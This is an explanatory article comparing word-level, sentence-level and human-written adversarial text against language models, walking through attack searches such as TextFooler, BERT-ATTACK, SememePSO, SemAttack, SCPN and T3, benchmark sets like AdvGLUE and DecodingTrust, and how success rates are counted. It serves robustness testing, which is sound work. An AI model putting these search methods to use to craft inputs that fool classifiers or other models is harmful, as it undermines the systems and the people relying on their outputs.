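# Word-level, sentence-level and human-written adversarial text: which misleads language models most

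## What is adversarial text, and how are the three families told apart?

Adversarial text is input that leads a language model to a wrong answer although a human reader still gives the right one. A person or a program can make it by changing an ordinary sentence, or a person can write it from scratch. "Language model" here ranges from BERT, a 2018 Google model that researchers adapted to single tasks such as sorting reviews, to today's chat models. Researchers use adversarial text mainly to test models. If a model sorts 94% of film reviews correctly but changes its answer because one noun has become plural, the 94% overstates its ability.

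The idea of adversarial examples comes from image recognition, where two pictures can look identical to a person but get different labels from a classifier. In text, a reader can see every changed letter, so *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) defines an adversarial example as an altered text that makes the model err while meeting certain constraints. These may concern meaning, grammar, overlap with the original wording, or whether a reader would suspect tampering. One example uses a line from a film review, "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd." Changing "film" to "films" reversed the label given by a BERT model trained to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, although the change would not alter a reader's understanding of the reviewer's opinion.

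Changing "skip" to "see", however, would make the review recommend the film, so a model that answered "positive" would be right. Validity therefore requires that human readers still give the changed text its original label. Naturalness is a separate requirement that readers take the text for ordinary human writing, so a review full of typos can be valid without being natural. Keeping the meaning usually keeps the label, but Morris and colleagues point out an exception. If the task is to tell modern English from Shakespeare's, swapping "why" for "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the right answer.

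The same review can illustrate all three families. A word-level attack changes single words, as in the "films" example. A sentence-level attack either rewrites the whole review ("Buy the Philip Glass soundtrack and give the film a miss") or leaves it intact and adds something irrelevant, such as a meaningless username at the end. For a human-crafted example, a person may write a review from scratch that looks tricky, such as "I used to prefer this film to its soundtrack, but now I would just buy the CD."

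Only the plural version is a recorded failure. The others illustrate the construction, though recorded cases of both kinds exist. *An LLM Can Fool Itself* (Xu, Kong and colleagues, 2023) appended "@kjdjq2" to a review that called a film corny but "kind of heartwarming", and GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, changed its answer from positive to negative. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) includes a template-made review that a model classified as negative: "I think this movie is perfect, but I used to think it was annoying."

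### The tasks

*Adversarial GLUE* (AdvGLUE) brings the three families together in one test set. It contains 4,978 adversarial items across five tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of English language tests. Most of the other studies use the same tasks.

Sentiment analysis is the simplest: decide whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. In duplicate-question detection the model sees two questions from the website Quora and decides whether they ask the same thing. One AdvGLUE item replaces "influenced" with "infected" in a question about which strangers have shaped your life most, after which the model no longer recognises its duplicate. (It is also a fair warning about how loosely a program's "synonyms" can fit.)

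In natural language inference (NLI), a model is given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or is neutral to it. Suppose the premise is that a cleaning job takes three hours, and the hypothesis is that it takes less than six. The hypothesis follows, but a model answered "contradiction" to an AdvGLUE item of this kind. Some versions of the task merge "neutral" and "contradiction" into one label, which leaves two possible answers.

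In question answering, the model reads a passage and finds the answer in it. AdvGLUE includes only a simpler version of this task, in which the model gets a question and a single sentence and decides whether the sentence contains the answer. Studies of newer models also use multiple-choice exams and school mathematics.

### Unit and author

The three families are named by two different criteria. "Word-level" and "sentence-level" refer to the unit of text that changes, while "human-crafted" refers to who makes the change. An example can therefore be both word-level and human-crafted. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) paid 43 crowdworkers to write such examples for *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*. The workers could replace individual words in existing film reviews but could not insert or delete any, and after each round they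 saw how a sentiment classifier now labelled the text.

Sentence-level text can also be hard to classify as human-written or machine-written. In one AdvGLUE attack, a program appends "and true is true", a phrase researchers came up with, to the hypothesis of an NLI item. In the work of Xu and colleagues, a language model writes the paraphrases.

In practice, the items in AdvGLUE differ in whether they were made from a clean text. The word-level and sentence-level items are altered GLUE items, while the human-crafted ones come from templates, crowdworkers or older adversarial test sets. This difference matters more than authorship for the arithmetic below, because results before and after alteration can be compared only when an item has a clean original.

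### Where the borders move

Typos are the hardest case to classify. AdvGLUE counts "fo01ish" for "foolish" as a word-level change. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a study of how small changes in wording or layout affect recent models, also treats typos as word-level. Other papers put typos in a separate character-level category, including *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) and *PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which alters the instruction given to the model rather than the test items. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) lists typos under the character level and misspellings under the word level, but the difference between the two is unclear.

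Whether typos count as word-level attacks affects any comparison of the three families, because 933 of the 2,546 word-level items in the AdvGLUE test set (37%) contain them.

The sentence level is no steadier, as the filing of four common changes shows:

| Change | Wang and colleagues (AdvGLUE) | Xu and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues | Romanou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelled word | word | character | character | word |
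| Word replaced by a near-synonym | word | word | word | paraphrasing |
| Whole text reworded | sentence | sentence | "semantic" | paraphrasing |
| Meaningless characters added at the end | sentence | character or sentence, by length | sentence | padding |

Xu and colleagues classify adding up to two stray characters to the end of a sentence as a character-level change, but adding a short random username there as a sentence-level one. In *PromptRobust*, Zhu and colleagues use "sentence-level" only for appended text. Their "semantic" level consists of instructions they wrote in six other languages and translated into English. The sentence-level results in *PromptRobust* therefore measure the effect of distracting text, not of paraphrase.

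Some sources supply test items to two families. AdvGLUE draws on two older collections of test methods, StressTest and CheckList, for both sentence-level and human-written items. From StressTest it takes the phrase "and true is true" as a sentence-level distraction, and a set of numerical reasoning problems, which it calls human-crafted. From CheckList it takes random web addresses and usernames as distractions, and hand-written templates about negation and the order of events. If a study reports "CheckList" as one attack, readers can't tell which family it means. *DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a broad examination of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, reports the two separately, and GPT-4 failed on about 33% of the CheckList distractions and 12% of the templates.

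The last borderline case is AdvSQuAD, a set of distracting sentences that resemble the answer to a question but don't answer it. In one item, the question is what day the Super Bowl took place, and the distracting sentence is about the date of a "Champ Bowl". Zang and colleagues classify these sentences as sentence-level because the original work adds them to an existing paragraph. AdvGLUE keeps only the question and the distracting sentence, and classifies the pair as human-crafted.

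### Target and surrogate models

A program has to try changes and observe how a model responds to discover that "films" works where a hundred other changes do not. The target model is the one that the text is meant to make answer wrongly. An attack is tailored if the program queries the target while developing the text, and transferred if it develops the text on a different model, called the surrogate, before giving it to the target. *SEP-Attack* (2026), a recent transferred attack, works without any information about the target.

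Tailored attacks differ in how much access they have to the model. An attacker who can see the model's internal numbers can calculate which words most affect its decision. An attacker who can't see them can still send text and read the answers, which is all a paying customer of a commercial model can do. But each query costs money and a search may need thousands, so much of the work on large commercial models relies on transfer, which means reusing text made to fool a different model.

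The GPT results in *DecodingTrust* all use transferred text, which is made to mislead one model and then tested on another. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on AdvGLUE, whose word-level changes came from searches on BERT and its relative RoBERTa, and on a second set they made using three open chat models (Alpaca, Vicuna and StableVicuna). Xu and colleagues object that transferred text probably cannot measure a target model's real robustness. Their method, PromptAttack, asks the target to write a changed sentence that keeps the original meaning but that the target itself will misjudge.

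The objection has force, because a model that withstands a transferred attack may be sturdy, or the text may exploit weaknesses that only the surrogate has. In *PromptRobust*, Zhu and colleagues ran their search on ChatGPT but found it too expensive to repeat on GPT-4, so they tested GPT-4 with the instructions developed against ChatGPT. GPT-4 held up better, and they concede that weak transfer may be the reason. But transferred sets have the advantage that every model faces the same items. When attacks are tailored to each model, a difference between two scores may come from the models or from the items.

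Human-written attacks can also be either tailored or transferred. The crowdworkers in Mozes and colleagues' study saw the classifier's prediction as they worked, so their attack was tailored to it. ANLI, a set of NLI items that AdvGLUE also uses, was written by people trying to fool the models available at the time. Its items were tailored to those models but are transferred when used to test later ones.

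Some changes involve no search. Romanou and colleagues add typos, extra spaces or padding by fixed rules that are the same for every model, and "and true is true" is also added by a fixed rule. These changes use no surrogate, so neither label applies. They show how well a model handles ordinary messy text. A search looks for changes that cause the model to make errors, so it should reduce performance more than fixed changes of the same type.

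### Counting success

Suppose a test has *N* items. For item *i*, write $x_i$ for the clean text, $x'_i$ for the adversarial text, $y_i$ for the right answer and $f$ for the model. The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Robust accuracy is the share of adversarial items that the model gets right:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \mathbb{1}[f(x'_i) = y_i]$$

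Attack success rate sounds like its mirror image, and in some studies it is. Xu and colleagues define it more narrowly. They count only the items that the model answered correctly in the clean version, and ask what share of those the attack turned wrong:

$$\text{success (of items first answered correctly)} = \frac{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[f(x_i) = y_i]\cdot\mathbb{1}[f(x'_i) \neq y_i]}{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[f(x_i) = y_i]}$$

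The formula in the AdvGLUE paper is meant to measure the same thing, but it divides item by item, so it is undefined wherever the model was already wrong before the attack. If the changed sentence differs too much from the original, Xu and colleagues restore the original and the item counts as a failed attack.

In *DecodingTrust*, Wang and colleagues equate robust accuracy with 1 minus the attack success rate. Turned round, this gives

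$$\text{success (all errors)} = 1 - \text{robust accuracy}$$

and every wrong answer now counts for the attack, including those that the model would have given anyway.

Zhu and colleagues use a third measure, the performance drop rate:

$$\text{performance drop rate} = 1 - \frac{\text{score under attack}}{\text{clean score}}$$

They chose a ratio because their tasks are scored in different units. A proportional loss can be calculated for both translation quality and sentiment classifier accuracy, for example. The rate is negative when a model does better on the changed text, which does happen.

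In a hypothetical test of 100 items, the model answers 80 correctly when the text is clean and 60 under attack, and no wrong answer becomes right.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 60 / 100 | 60% |
| Success, of items first answered correctly | 20 / 80 | 25% |
| Success, all errors | 40 / 100 | 40% |
| Performance drop rate | 1 − 60 / 80 | 25% |
| Drop in accuracy | 80 − 60 | 20 points |

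The same model and attack have produced a "success rate" of either 25% or 40%. The last row can also mislead. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of such measures, allows an accuracy drop to be either a difference or a percentage, so "a drop of 20" and "a drop of 25%" can describe the same result. *DecodingTrust* reports its performance drop in points.

The gap between the two success rates depends on the model's clean accuracy. With clean accuracy *c* and robust accuracy *r*, and still assuming that no wrong answer becomes right, the narrow rate is $1 - r/c$ and the broad rate is $1 - r$, so they differ by $r(1-c)/c$. In the example, the gap is 15 points. If clean accuracy rises to 95% and robust accuracy stays at 60%, the gap shrinks to about 3 points. Mozes and colleagues use the broad rate, dividing by all the texts that their workers changed, but this makes little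 difference because their classifier was 93.8% accurate on clean reviews. The choice of rate matters much more for a weak model on a hard task. On a task with two equally common answers, a model that guesses at random has a broad attack success rate of 50% even if no text is changed.

The narrow success rate and the performance drop rate are equal only if every answer that was wrong before the attack stays wrong. Suppose that 5 of the 20 items the model first got wrong come out right under attack, while the total correct stays at 60. Then only 55 of the original 80 correct answers survived, so the narrow success rate is 25 out of 80, or 31%. The performance drop rate is still 25%, because it compares only the totals.

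These figures can't be compared with the rate at which people get a model to break its own rules, which is a different measure even when it is called "attack success rate".

A human-crafted item without a clean original can only be scored with the broad count, because there is no pre-attack answer to check. A study that compares the three families must either use the broad count for all of them, as *DecodingTrust* does, or mix two measures in one table. Either way, the human-crafted figure may include failures that the narrow count would exclude from the other two. A model may fail a problem about cleaning times because the wording misled it, or because it could not do that kind of arithmetic in any wording, and the success rate is the same in both cases.

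## How does a word-level attack choose which word to change?

Most word-level attacks remove each word of the clean text in turn and measure how far the target model's confidence in the right answer falls. They start with the word whose removal lowers confidence the most and try replacements until the answer changes. *Explain2Attack* (2020) describes this as the common strategy, with the condition that the altered sentence must stay close in meaning to the original.

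### The common search

TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), follows this pattern closely. Write the clean text as $x = (w_1, \dots, w_n)$, its right label as $y$, and the model's confidence in that label as $p_y(x)$, a number between 0 and 1. The search then runs as follows:

1. Delete each word in turn and score it by the fall in confidence, $I_i = p_y(x) - p_y(x_{\setminus i})$, where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the text without word $i$. Sort the words by score and set aside very common ones such as "the" and "when", because replacing them tends to wreck the grammar.
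2. For the highest-scoring word, list up to 50 words of similar meaning.
3. Discard any candidate that is a different part of speech. Put each of the others into the sentence, and discard it if the new sentence is too unlike the original.
4. Query the model with each surviving version. If none changes the label, keep the replacement that lowers confidence most and go on to the next word.
5. If some versions do change the label, stop and output the one most similar to the original. If the words run out first, the attack has failed.

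If deleting a word changes the predicted label, TextFooler adds the new label's gain in confidence to the word's score. With two labels, this gain equals the original label's loss, so the score doubles but the ranking of the words stays the same. The added term can change the ranking only when there are three or more labels.

The similarity checks compare vectors, the lists of numbers by which a neural network represents a word or a sentence. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

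$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The cosine between two word vectors equals 1 when they point the same way. In TextFooler, Jin and colleagues accept a replacement word only if its cosine with the original is above 0.7. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) gives TextFooler's threshold as 0.5, which allows looser synonyms. Results reported for "TextFooler" in two studies may therefore come from different searches.

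As a constrained optimisation problem, the attack looks for the changed text $x'$ that solves

$$\min_{x'}\ d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \neq y,\quad w'_i \in C(w_i) \cup \{w_i\},\quad \mathrm{Sim}(x, x') \geq \epsilon$$

where $d$ counts the changed words, $f$ gives the model's label, $C(w_i)$ is the list of permitted replacements for word $i$, and $\epsilon$ is the lowest acceptable similarity. Trying every combination is hopeless. A 17-word sentence with 11 replacements for each word has $12^{17}$ versions, or about two billion billion. The search above needs at most 205 queries for the same sentence: one for the clean text, 17 for the deletions and 187 for the replacements. It is a "greedy" search, meaning that it takes the best option at each word and never goes back, so it can miss two changes that work only together.

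### A worked example

The review and all the scores in this example are invented. A classifier labels the review "The acting is superb and the story is moving" positive with confidence 0.96.

| Word removed | Confidence in "positive" | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| moving | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| acting | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| story | 0.94 | 0.02 |

The search starts with "superb" and then turns to "moving". It requires a sentence similarity of at least 0.85.

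| Original word | Candidate | Similarity | Confidence in "positive" | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | superbly | – | – | discarded: an adverb |
| superb | excellent | 0.97 | 0.95 | no flip |
| superb | splendid | 0.95 | 0.88 | no flip |
| superb | grand | 0.90 | 0.74 | no flip, but kept |
| moving | mobile | 0.78 | – | discarded: too dissimilar |
| moving | touching | 0.89 | 0.61 | no flip |
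| moving | affecting | 0.88 | 0.44 | flips the label: chosen |
| moving | stirring | 0.86 | 0.37 | flips the label |

With "grand" in place, either "affecting" or "stirring" would push the confidence below one half. TextFooler chooses "affecting" because it keeps the sentence closer to the original, although "stirring" misleads the model more strongly. The result is "The acting is grand and the story is affecting", which a reader would still call positive. The search took 16 queries: one for the clean text, nine for deletions and six for candidates. It did not check whether "splendid" would have worked as well as "grand" after "moving" was replaced.

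### Does the ranking matter?

To test whether the choice of words matters, Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words but picked them at random. On one-sentence film reviews, this lowered BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 68.3%. Replacing the highest-scoring words instead lowered it to 11.5%.

In *BERT-ATTACK*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) reversed the usual order on an NLI task, starting with the words that mattered least. Accuracy still fell from 85.1% to 27.2%, compared with a fall to 7.9% in the usual order. The search could move on to more words when the early changes had little effect, and it changed 15.0% of the words in reverse order, up from 8.8%. Ranking therefore seems mainly to reduce the number of changes needed, and an attacker with no limit on changes could still lower accuracy substantially without it.

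### How the main methods differ

| Method | Choice of words | Source of replacements | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger (2018) | fall in confidence without the word | typos and nearby word vectors | greedy |
| TextFooler (2019) | fall in confidence without the word | word vectors tuned for synonyms | greedy |
| SememePSO (2019) | no ranking | words that share units of meaning | particle swarm |
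| BERT-ATTACK (2020) | fall in confidence with the word hidden | BERT's predictions | greedy |
| SemAttack (2022) | no ranking | typos, a thesaurus and BERT's vectors | gradient descent |

*TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) saves queries on long documents by ranking sentences before words. Its program gives the model each sentence alone and drops any whose label differs from the whole document's. It then deletes words one at a time from the remaining sentences to find the important ones. It makes five altered versions, or "bugs", of each important word. For "foolish", these are "f oolish", "folish", "fooilsh", "fo0lish" and the near-synonym "silly". The program keeps the bug that most lowers the model's confidence.

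Typos worked well on the classifiers of the time because those models looked words up in a fixed dictionary and treated every misspelt word as the same unknown word. BERT splits rare words into pieces, so a typo gives it unfamiliar fragments. When an attacker can see the model's parameters, TextBugger ranks words by a derivative instead of by deletion. The derivative is the rate at which the model's confidence changes as the word's vector changes.

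Ordinary word vectors place words close together if they occur in similar contexts, so "worst" can be very close to "better". TextFooler uses vectors that other researchers had adjusted to bring synonyms together, but each word still has only one vector, even if it has several senses.

**BERT-ATTACK** gets its replacement words from BERT in its original form, a masked language model trained to fill in hidden words. To score a word, the program replaces it with a marker in the target model's input instead of deleting it. To find replacements, it leaves the word visible to BERT. Li and colleagues explain that if "cat" is hidden in "I like the cat", "dog" fits just as well. When BERT can see the word, its predictions lean towards the word's meaning as well as the context. One pass through BERT yields 48 candidates for every position in the text. For a rare word that BERT splits into pieces,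 the program combines predictions for the pieces and keeps the most fluent combinations.

**SememePSO**, the method in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, changes both the source of replacements and the search. It takes replacements from HowNet, a hand-made dictionary that describes more than 100,000 English and Chinese words using about 2,000 sememes, the smallest units of meaning. One word may replace another if they have a sense with identical sememes. This gives 11 to 14 replacements per word on average, compared with about three from the thesaurus WordNet. WordNet has no synonym for "pie", while HowNet gives "cake", "pizza", "cheese", "popcorn" and dozens more. Zang and colleagues count many of these as appropriate. They may well leave the sentiment of a film review unchanged, but replacing "pie" with "popcorn" changes which food the sentence describes.

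The search uses particle swarm optimisation. It starts with sixty versions of the sentence, each with one word replaced at random. It scores each version by the target model's confidence in the wrong label and ends as soon as one misleads the model. Otherwise it changes each version by copying some words from that version's best earlier state and some from the best state any version has reached. It is more likely to copy from the version's own best in early rounds and from the overall best in later rounds. It also makes further random replacements to avoid settling too soon, but these become less likely as more words differ from the original and stop once half do. The search ends after 20 rounds if no version has succeeded.

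Zang and colleagues then swapped the parts of different methods to see which ones helped. Against BERT on one-sentence film reviews, the success rate among items first answered correctly was:

| Replacements | Greedy search | Particle swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors, filtered by a language model | 56.2% | 74.4% |
| WordNet synonyms | 64.6% | 80.9% |
| Sememes | 74.8% | 91.2% |

Swarm search adds 16 to 18 points over greedy search whichever set of replacements it uses, so greedy search misses many combinations that would work. A larger set of replacements helps about as much, but it also includes words that are less close in meaning to the originals.

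*SemAttack* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) pools three kinds of replacement: typos, WordNet synonyms, and neighbours in BERT's vector space. BERT gives a word a different vector in each context, which helps separate the word's different meanings. The neighbours of "experienced" include "encountered" when it is a verb and "skilled" when it is an adjective.

SemAttack needs access to the target's internal numbers, or to those of a surrogate. It adds a small shift $e^*$ to the vectors of the whole text and adjusts it by gradient descent, that is, by repeated small steps in the direction that most reduces

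$$\lVert e^*\rVert + c \cdot g(x'), \qquad g(x') = \max\Big(z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i,\ -\kappa\Big)$$

Here $z_i$ is the model's raw score for label $i$. The first term keeps the shift small. The second falls as a wrong label's score rises relative to the right label's, and stops falling once the wrong label leads by $\kappa$. The constant $c$ sets the balance between the two terms. After each step, the program replaces every shifted vector with the nearest permitted word. For most vectors this is the original word, but where it is a different one, the same calculation has chosen both the word to change and its replacement.

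AdvGLUE includes a combined attack of this type under the name CompAttack, which *DecodingTrust* lists as SemAttack.

### What the search cost

The original papers report the following results for BERT classifiers and the commercial sentiment services of 2018. These targets are old, so the figures are weak evidence about current models.

| Method | Target and text | Queries per text | Words changed | Effect |
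|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | Amazon's sentiment service, long film reviews | not given (4.6 seconds) | 1.2% | 100% success |
| TextFooler | BERT, one-sentence film reviews | 166 | 16.7% | accuracy 86.0% to 11.5% |
| TextFooler | BERT, long film reviews | 1,134 | 6.1% | accuracy 90.9% to 13.6% |
| BERT-ATTACK | BERT, long film reviews | 454 | 4.4% | accuracy 90.9% to 11.4% |
| SememePSO | BERT, film reviews of 10 to 100 words | about 1,200 at most | 3.7% | 98.7% success |
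| SemAttack | BERT, five-star business reviews | uses gradients | 4.3% | accuracy 70.6% to 2.4% |

SememePSO tries at most 1,200 versions of a text, 60 in each of 20 rounds. Wang and colleagues report a 97.6% success rate for SemAttack, counting every wrong answer. BERT had already misjudged 29.4% of the clean reviews. If it still misjudged all of those under attack, SemAttack's success rate on the reviews BERT had originally judged correctly would be 96.6%.

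Text length explains much of the variation in the number of queries an attack needs. Against BERT, TextFooler needed between five and eight queries per word, which came to 4,403 queries per article for fake-news articles averaging 885 words. In longer texts it changed a smaller share of the words but more words in total, from about three in a one-sentence review to about 13 in a long one. A limit stated as a percentage is therefore stricter for short texts. When Wang and colleagues built AdvGLUE, they discarded word-level items with more than 15% of the words changed, which allows three changes in a 20-word sentence.

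BERT-ATTACK used 60% fewer queries than TextFooler on the same long reviews, probably in part because it stops at the first candidate that flips the label, while TextFooler tests all the candidates for that word and takes the most similar. Hiding each word once takes around 215 queries for a review of average length, nearly half of BERT-ATTACK's total. Both attacks used far fewer queries than an earlier genetic algorithm, which Li and colleagues list at 6,493 per review.

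### Searching against a chat model

All these searches need a number that moves when a word changes. A BERT classifier supplies one, because its last layer produces a score for each label. A chat model produces text. In *DecodingTrust*, Wang and colleagues solved this by taking the probability that the model gives to each possible answer. Suppose the prompt asks for "positive" or "negative". If an answer consists of the tokens $t_1, \dots, t_m$ (the pieces of words that a model writes one at a time), its probability is

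$$p_y(x) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} P(t_j \mid \text{prompt}, x, t_1, \dots, t_{j-1})$$

This replaces the classifier's score, and the rest of the search can stay the same. Wang and colleagues adapted all five word-level methods this way to make AdvGLUE++, their second test set, which lowered GPT-4's accuracy more than AdvGLUE did. *aiXamine* (2025), a collection of safety and security tests for language models, still uses an adaptation of AdvGLUE++.

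Scoring words this way works only where the attacker can see the model's probabilities. If a service returns only an answer, the attacker can tell whether a change flipped the label but not how close it came, so nearly every word would get the same score. An attacker could estimate the probabilities by asking the same question many times and counting the answers, but reusing an attack built on another model takes fewer queries.

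Chat models can also give an answer that the prompt did not offer. When GPT-4 did so on AdvGLUE's reviews, it often called the sentiment neutral. A search over the listed labels is not designed to produce such answers.

### Letting a language model suggest the words

In *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) kept the usual ranking of words but took the replacements from a chat model, ChatGLM-Pro. Their program, LLM-Attack, gives ChatGLM-Pro the whole sentence and asks for 15 synonyms of one word that preserve the sentence's meaning and grammar, ranked by similarity. LLM-Attack does not change names or pronouns, and it rejects any sentence whose similarity to the original is below 0.9. It uses the model only to suggest synonyms that fit the context, whereas in PromptAttack the language model writes the entire changed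 sentence.

Against BERT it succeeded less often than TextFooler. But much of TextFooler's lead disappeared when Wang and colleagues gave it the same restrictions:

| Method | One-sentence film reviews | Long film reviews | Business reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, original settings | 89.8% | 98.7% | 94.9% |
| TextFooler, LLM-Attack's restrictions | 31.4% | 76.0% | 66.2% |
| LLM-Attack | 25.5% | 53.7% | 42.3% |

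On one-sentence reviews, the restrictions alone cut TextFooler's success by nearly two thirds, a far bigger effect than the choice between word vectors and a chat model. A word-level success rate therefore means little without the search's rules. The chat model did improve the quality of the text. The study's two human judges suspected a computer had altered it in 13.0% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the restricted TextFooler.

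### Where the replacements go wrong

People reject many of the examples these searches produce. When Wang and colleagues checked the unfiltered examples for AdvGLUE, which also included sentence-level attacks, they found that around 90% of the machine-made ones changed the meaning or misled the human annotators. Most of the published faults can each be traced to a particular step of the search.

Several bad substitutions come from the list of candidates. TextFooler turned "One man shows the ransom money to the other" into "One man testify the ransom money to the other", because "show" and "testify" are close in one sense (evidence shows, witnesses testify) and its word vectors don't separate senses. Masked language models predict words that fit the context, and opposites often fit equally well. BAE, another method that takes its replacements from BERT, changed "you'll be rewarded with some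 fine acting" to "some bad acting", and "this silly film" to "this wonderful film". Swaps like these change the correct label. BERT-ATTACK removes known antonyms in sentiment tasks for this reason, but Li and colleagues concede that some candidates are still antonyms or irrelevant words.

The checks miss other faults too. "A man with headphones is biking" became "A man with headphones is motorcycle", because "biking" can be a noun and so can pass as the same part of speech. TextFooler also changed "a south of the border melrose place" to "melrose spot", even though Melrose Place is a television series. The sentence check does prevent some bad choices. Without it, the same phrase became "melrose mise". But it did not stop BERT-ATTACK from changing "i highly recommend it" to "i inordinately recommend it", which keeps its label but is something few people would write.

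Whether a replacement is harmless can also depend on the task. Jin and colleagues give the example of changing "a kid is running" to "a girl is running". In a film review, that would hardly affect the verdict. In NLI, if the premise is that a kid with a red hat is running, the original hypothesis follows from it, but the right label for the new one is "neutral" because the kid may be a boy.

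## How do sentence-level attacks rewrite or extend a text?

A word-level search works because each word has a short list of possible replacements, but a sentence can be reworded in too many ways for a program to try them all. Sentence-level attacks get around this by either rewriting the whole sentence or leaving it intact and adding distracting text.

### One pair, changed both ways

*Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (Naik, Ravichander and colleagues, 2018) illustrates its distractions with the premise "Possibly no other country has had such a turbulent history," which entails the clean hypothesis. The two endings in the table come from the paper, while the paraphrase is invented.

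| Version | Hypothesis | Words it shares with the premise |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | The country's history has been turbulent | 4 of 6 |
| Paraphrase | The nation's past has been stormy | 1 of 6 |
| Distraction | The country's history has been turbulent and true is true | 4 of 10 |
| Distraction with "not" | The country's history has been turbulent and false is not true | 4 of 11 |

The hypothesis still follows in every row. But Naik and colleagues examined the errors of a leading NLI model and found that it tended to answer "neutral" when the two sentences shared very few words, and "contradiction" when there was a strong negation such as "not". The paraphrase keeps the claim but removes most of the shared words, so it could push such a model towards "neutral". The first distraction keeps every word of the hypothesis but lowers the proportion of shared words by adding others. The second also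 adds a "not" that has no bearing on the country.

Unlike adding these distractions, rewriting risks changing the correct answer. A careless paraphrase might read "No country has had a more turbulent history". In the premise, this is only "possibly" true, so the correct answer would become "neutral", and a model that gave it would have made no mistake.

### Templates, trees and rules

SCPN is a neural network that rewrites a sentence to fit a chosen grammatical structure. In *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018) trained it on more than 50 million sentence pairs from a collection built by machine translation. Each pair contains an English sentence and an English translation of its Czech counterpart. A parser analyzed the grammatical structure of both sentences, and the network learned to produce one from the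 other, given the parse tree of the sentence it had to produce.

The attack has four steps:

1. Choose a template, which is the top two levels of a grammatical tree. The template of "She drove home" is a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase.
2. Use one network to expand the template into a full tree that suits the sentence.
3. Use a second network to write a sentence with that tree.
4. Discard the result if it shares too few short word sequences with the original (an overlap below 0.5) or if the similarity of the two sentence vectors is below 0.7.

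One template consists of a prepositional phrase, a comma, a noun phrase and a verb phrase. It turned "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" into "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure". A sentiment classifier labeled the original correctly but mislabeled the rewrite.

SCPN generates paraphrases without feedback from the target model. Iyyer and colleagues ran ten templates on each sentence and counted a success if any of the paraphrases misled the classifier. The attack succeeded on 41.8% of held-out film-review sentences, compared with 20.2% for ten paraphrases made by back-translation, which mostly swaps words and leaves the grammar alone. The classifier was an LSTM, a type of network older than BERT, but the comparison suggests that changing syntax can mislead a model where rewording alone does not.

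Not every template suits every sentence. With one template, SCPN rewrote "You seem to be an excellent burglar when the time comes" as "can i get a good burglar when the time comes?" Crowdworkers rated 18.3% of SCPN's outputs as not paraphrases and another 19.3% as ungrammatical.

*T3* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2019) searches against a model. Its encoder follows a sentence's dependency tree, which records which word depends on which, and merges the word vectors upwards until one vector at the root represents the whole sentence. A decoder then goes back down the same tree and picks a word at each node. T3 uses gradient descent to find a small shift in the root vector that raises the wrong answer's score, the same kind of objective as SemAttack's. But SemAttack shifts each word's vector, while T3 shifts only the root vector, from which the decoder regenerates every word. Picking a word is an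 all-or-nothing step with no gradient, so during the search T3 uses a weighted blend of candidate words that gradually narrows to one word. The small shift and the fixed tree keep the output close to the original in form but don't guarantee the same meaning.

T3 was originally used to add a distracting sentence to a passage. For the question "Who ended the series in 1989?", it started from the false statement "Donald Trump ended the series in 1989", searched for a variant that would mislead the model, and appended "Donald Trump ends a program on 1988" to the passage. The model's answer changed from the correct one, Jonathan Powell, to Donald Trump. AdvGLUE instead uses T3 to rewrite existing sentences, sometimes changing very little. One item differs from its clean text only in having "had" instead of "has", so it can't be distinguished from a word-level change.

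T3 also allows an unusually direct comparison of the two levels, because the same program can shift either the root vector or the individual word vectors. When Wang and colleagues added a generated sentence to business reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 70.3% to 36.3% with the root version and to 0.7% with the word version. Changing each word separately made the attack stronger, but human judges preferred the root version's text about two thirds of the time.

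AdvFever rephrases claims with handwritten rules, without a neural network or search. Thorne and Vlachos (2019) describe the rules in *Adversarial attacks against Fact Extraction and VERification*, which tests systems that decide whether Wikipedia supports or refutes a claim. They suspected that the people who wrote the claims for FEVER, the standard dataset, had used only a few constructions, such as "X is a Y" and "X was directed by Y", so they wrote 65 rules to rephrase the most common ones. AdvGLUE uses only the 23 rules that preserve the relation between claim and evidence, and leaves out the rest, which negate the claim.

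One rule turns "X is a Y" into "There exists a Y called X". The system must give the same verdict even though such wording was rare in its training data. No program checks afterwards that the meaning is similar, because the rule is supposed to guarantee it. That assumption is reasonable for short factual claims but much less so for film reviews. In AdvGLUE, a reviewer's bet that the video game is more fun than the film became "There exists a lot more fun than the film", which "goes by the name of i 'll bet the video game". The model's answer flipped from negative to positive, an understandable error given how garbled the sentence had become.

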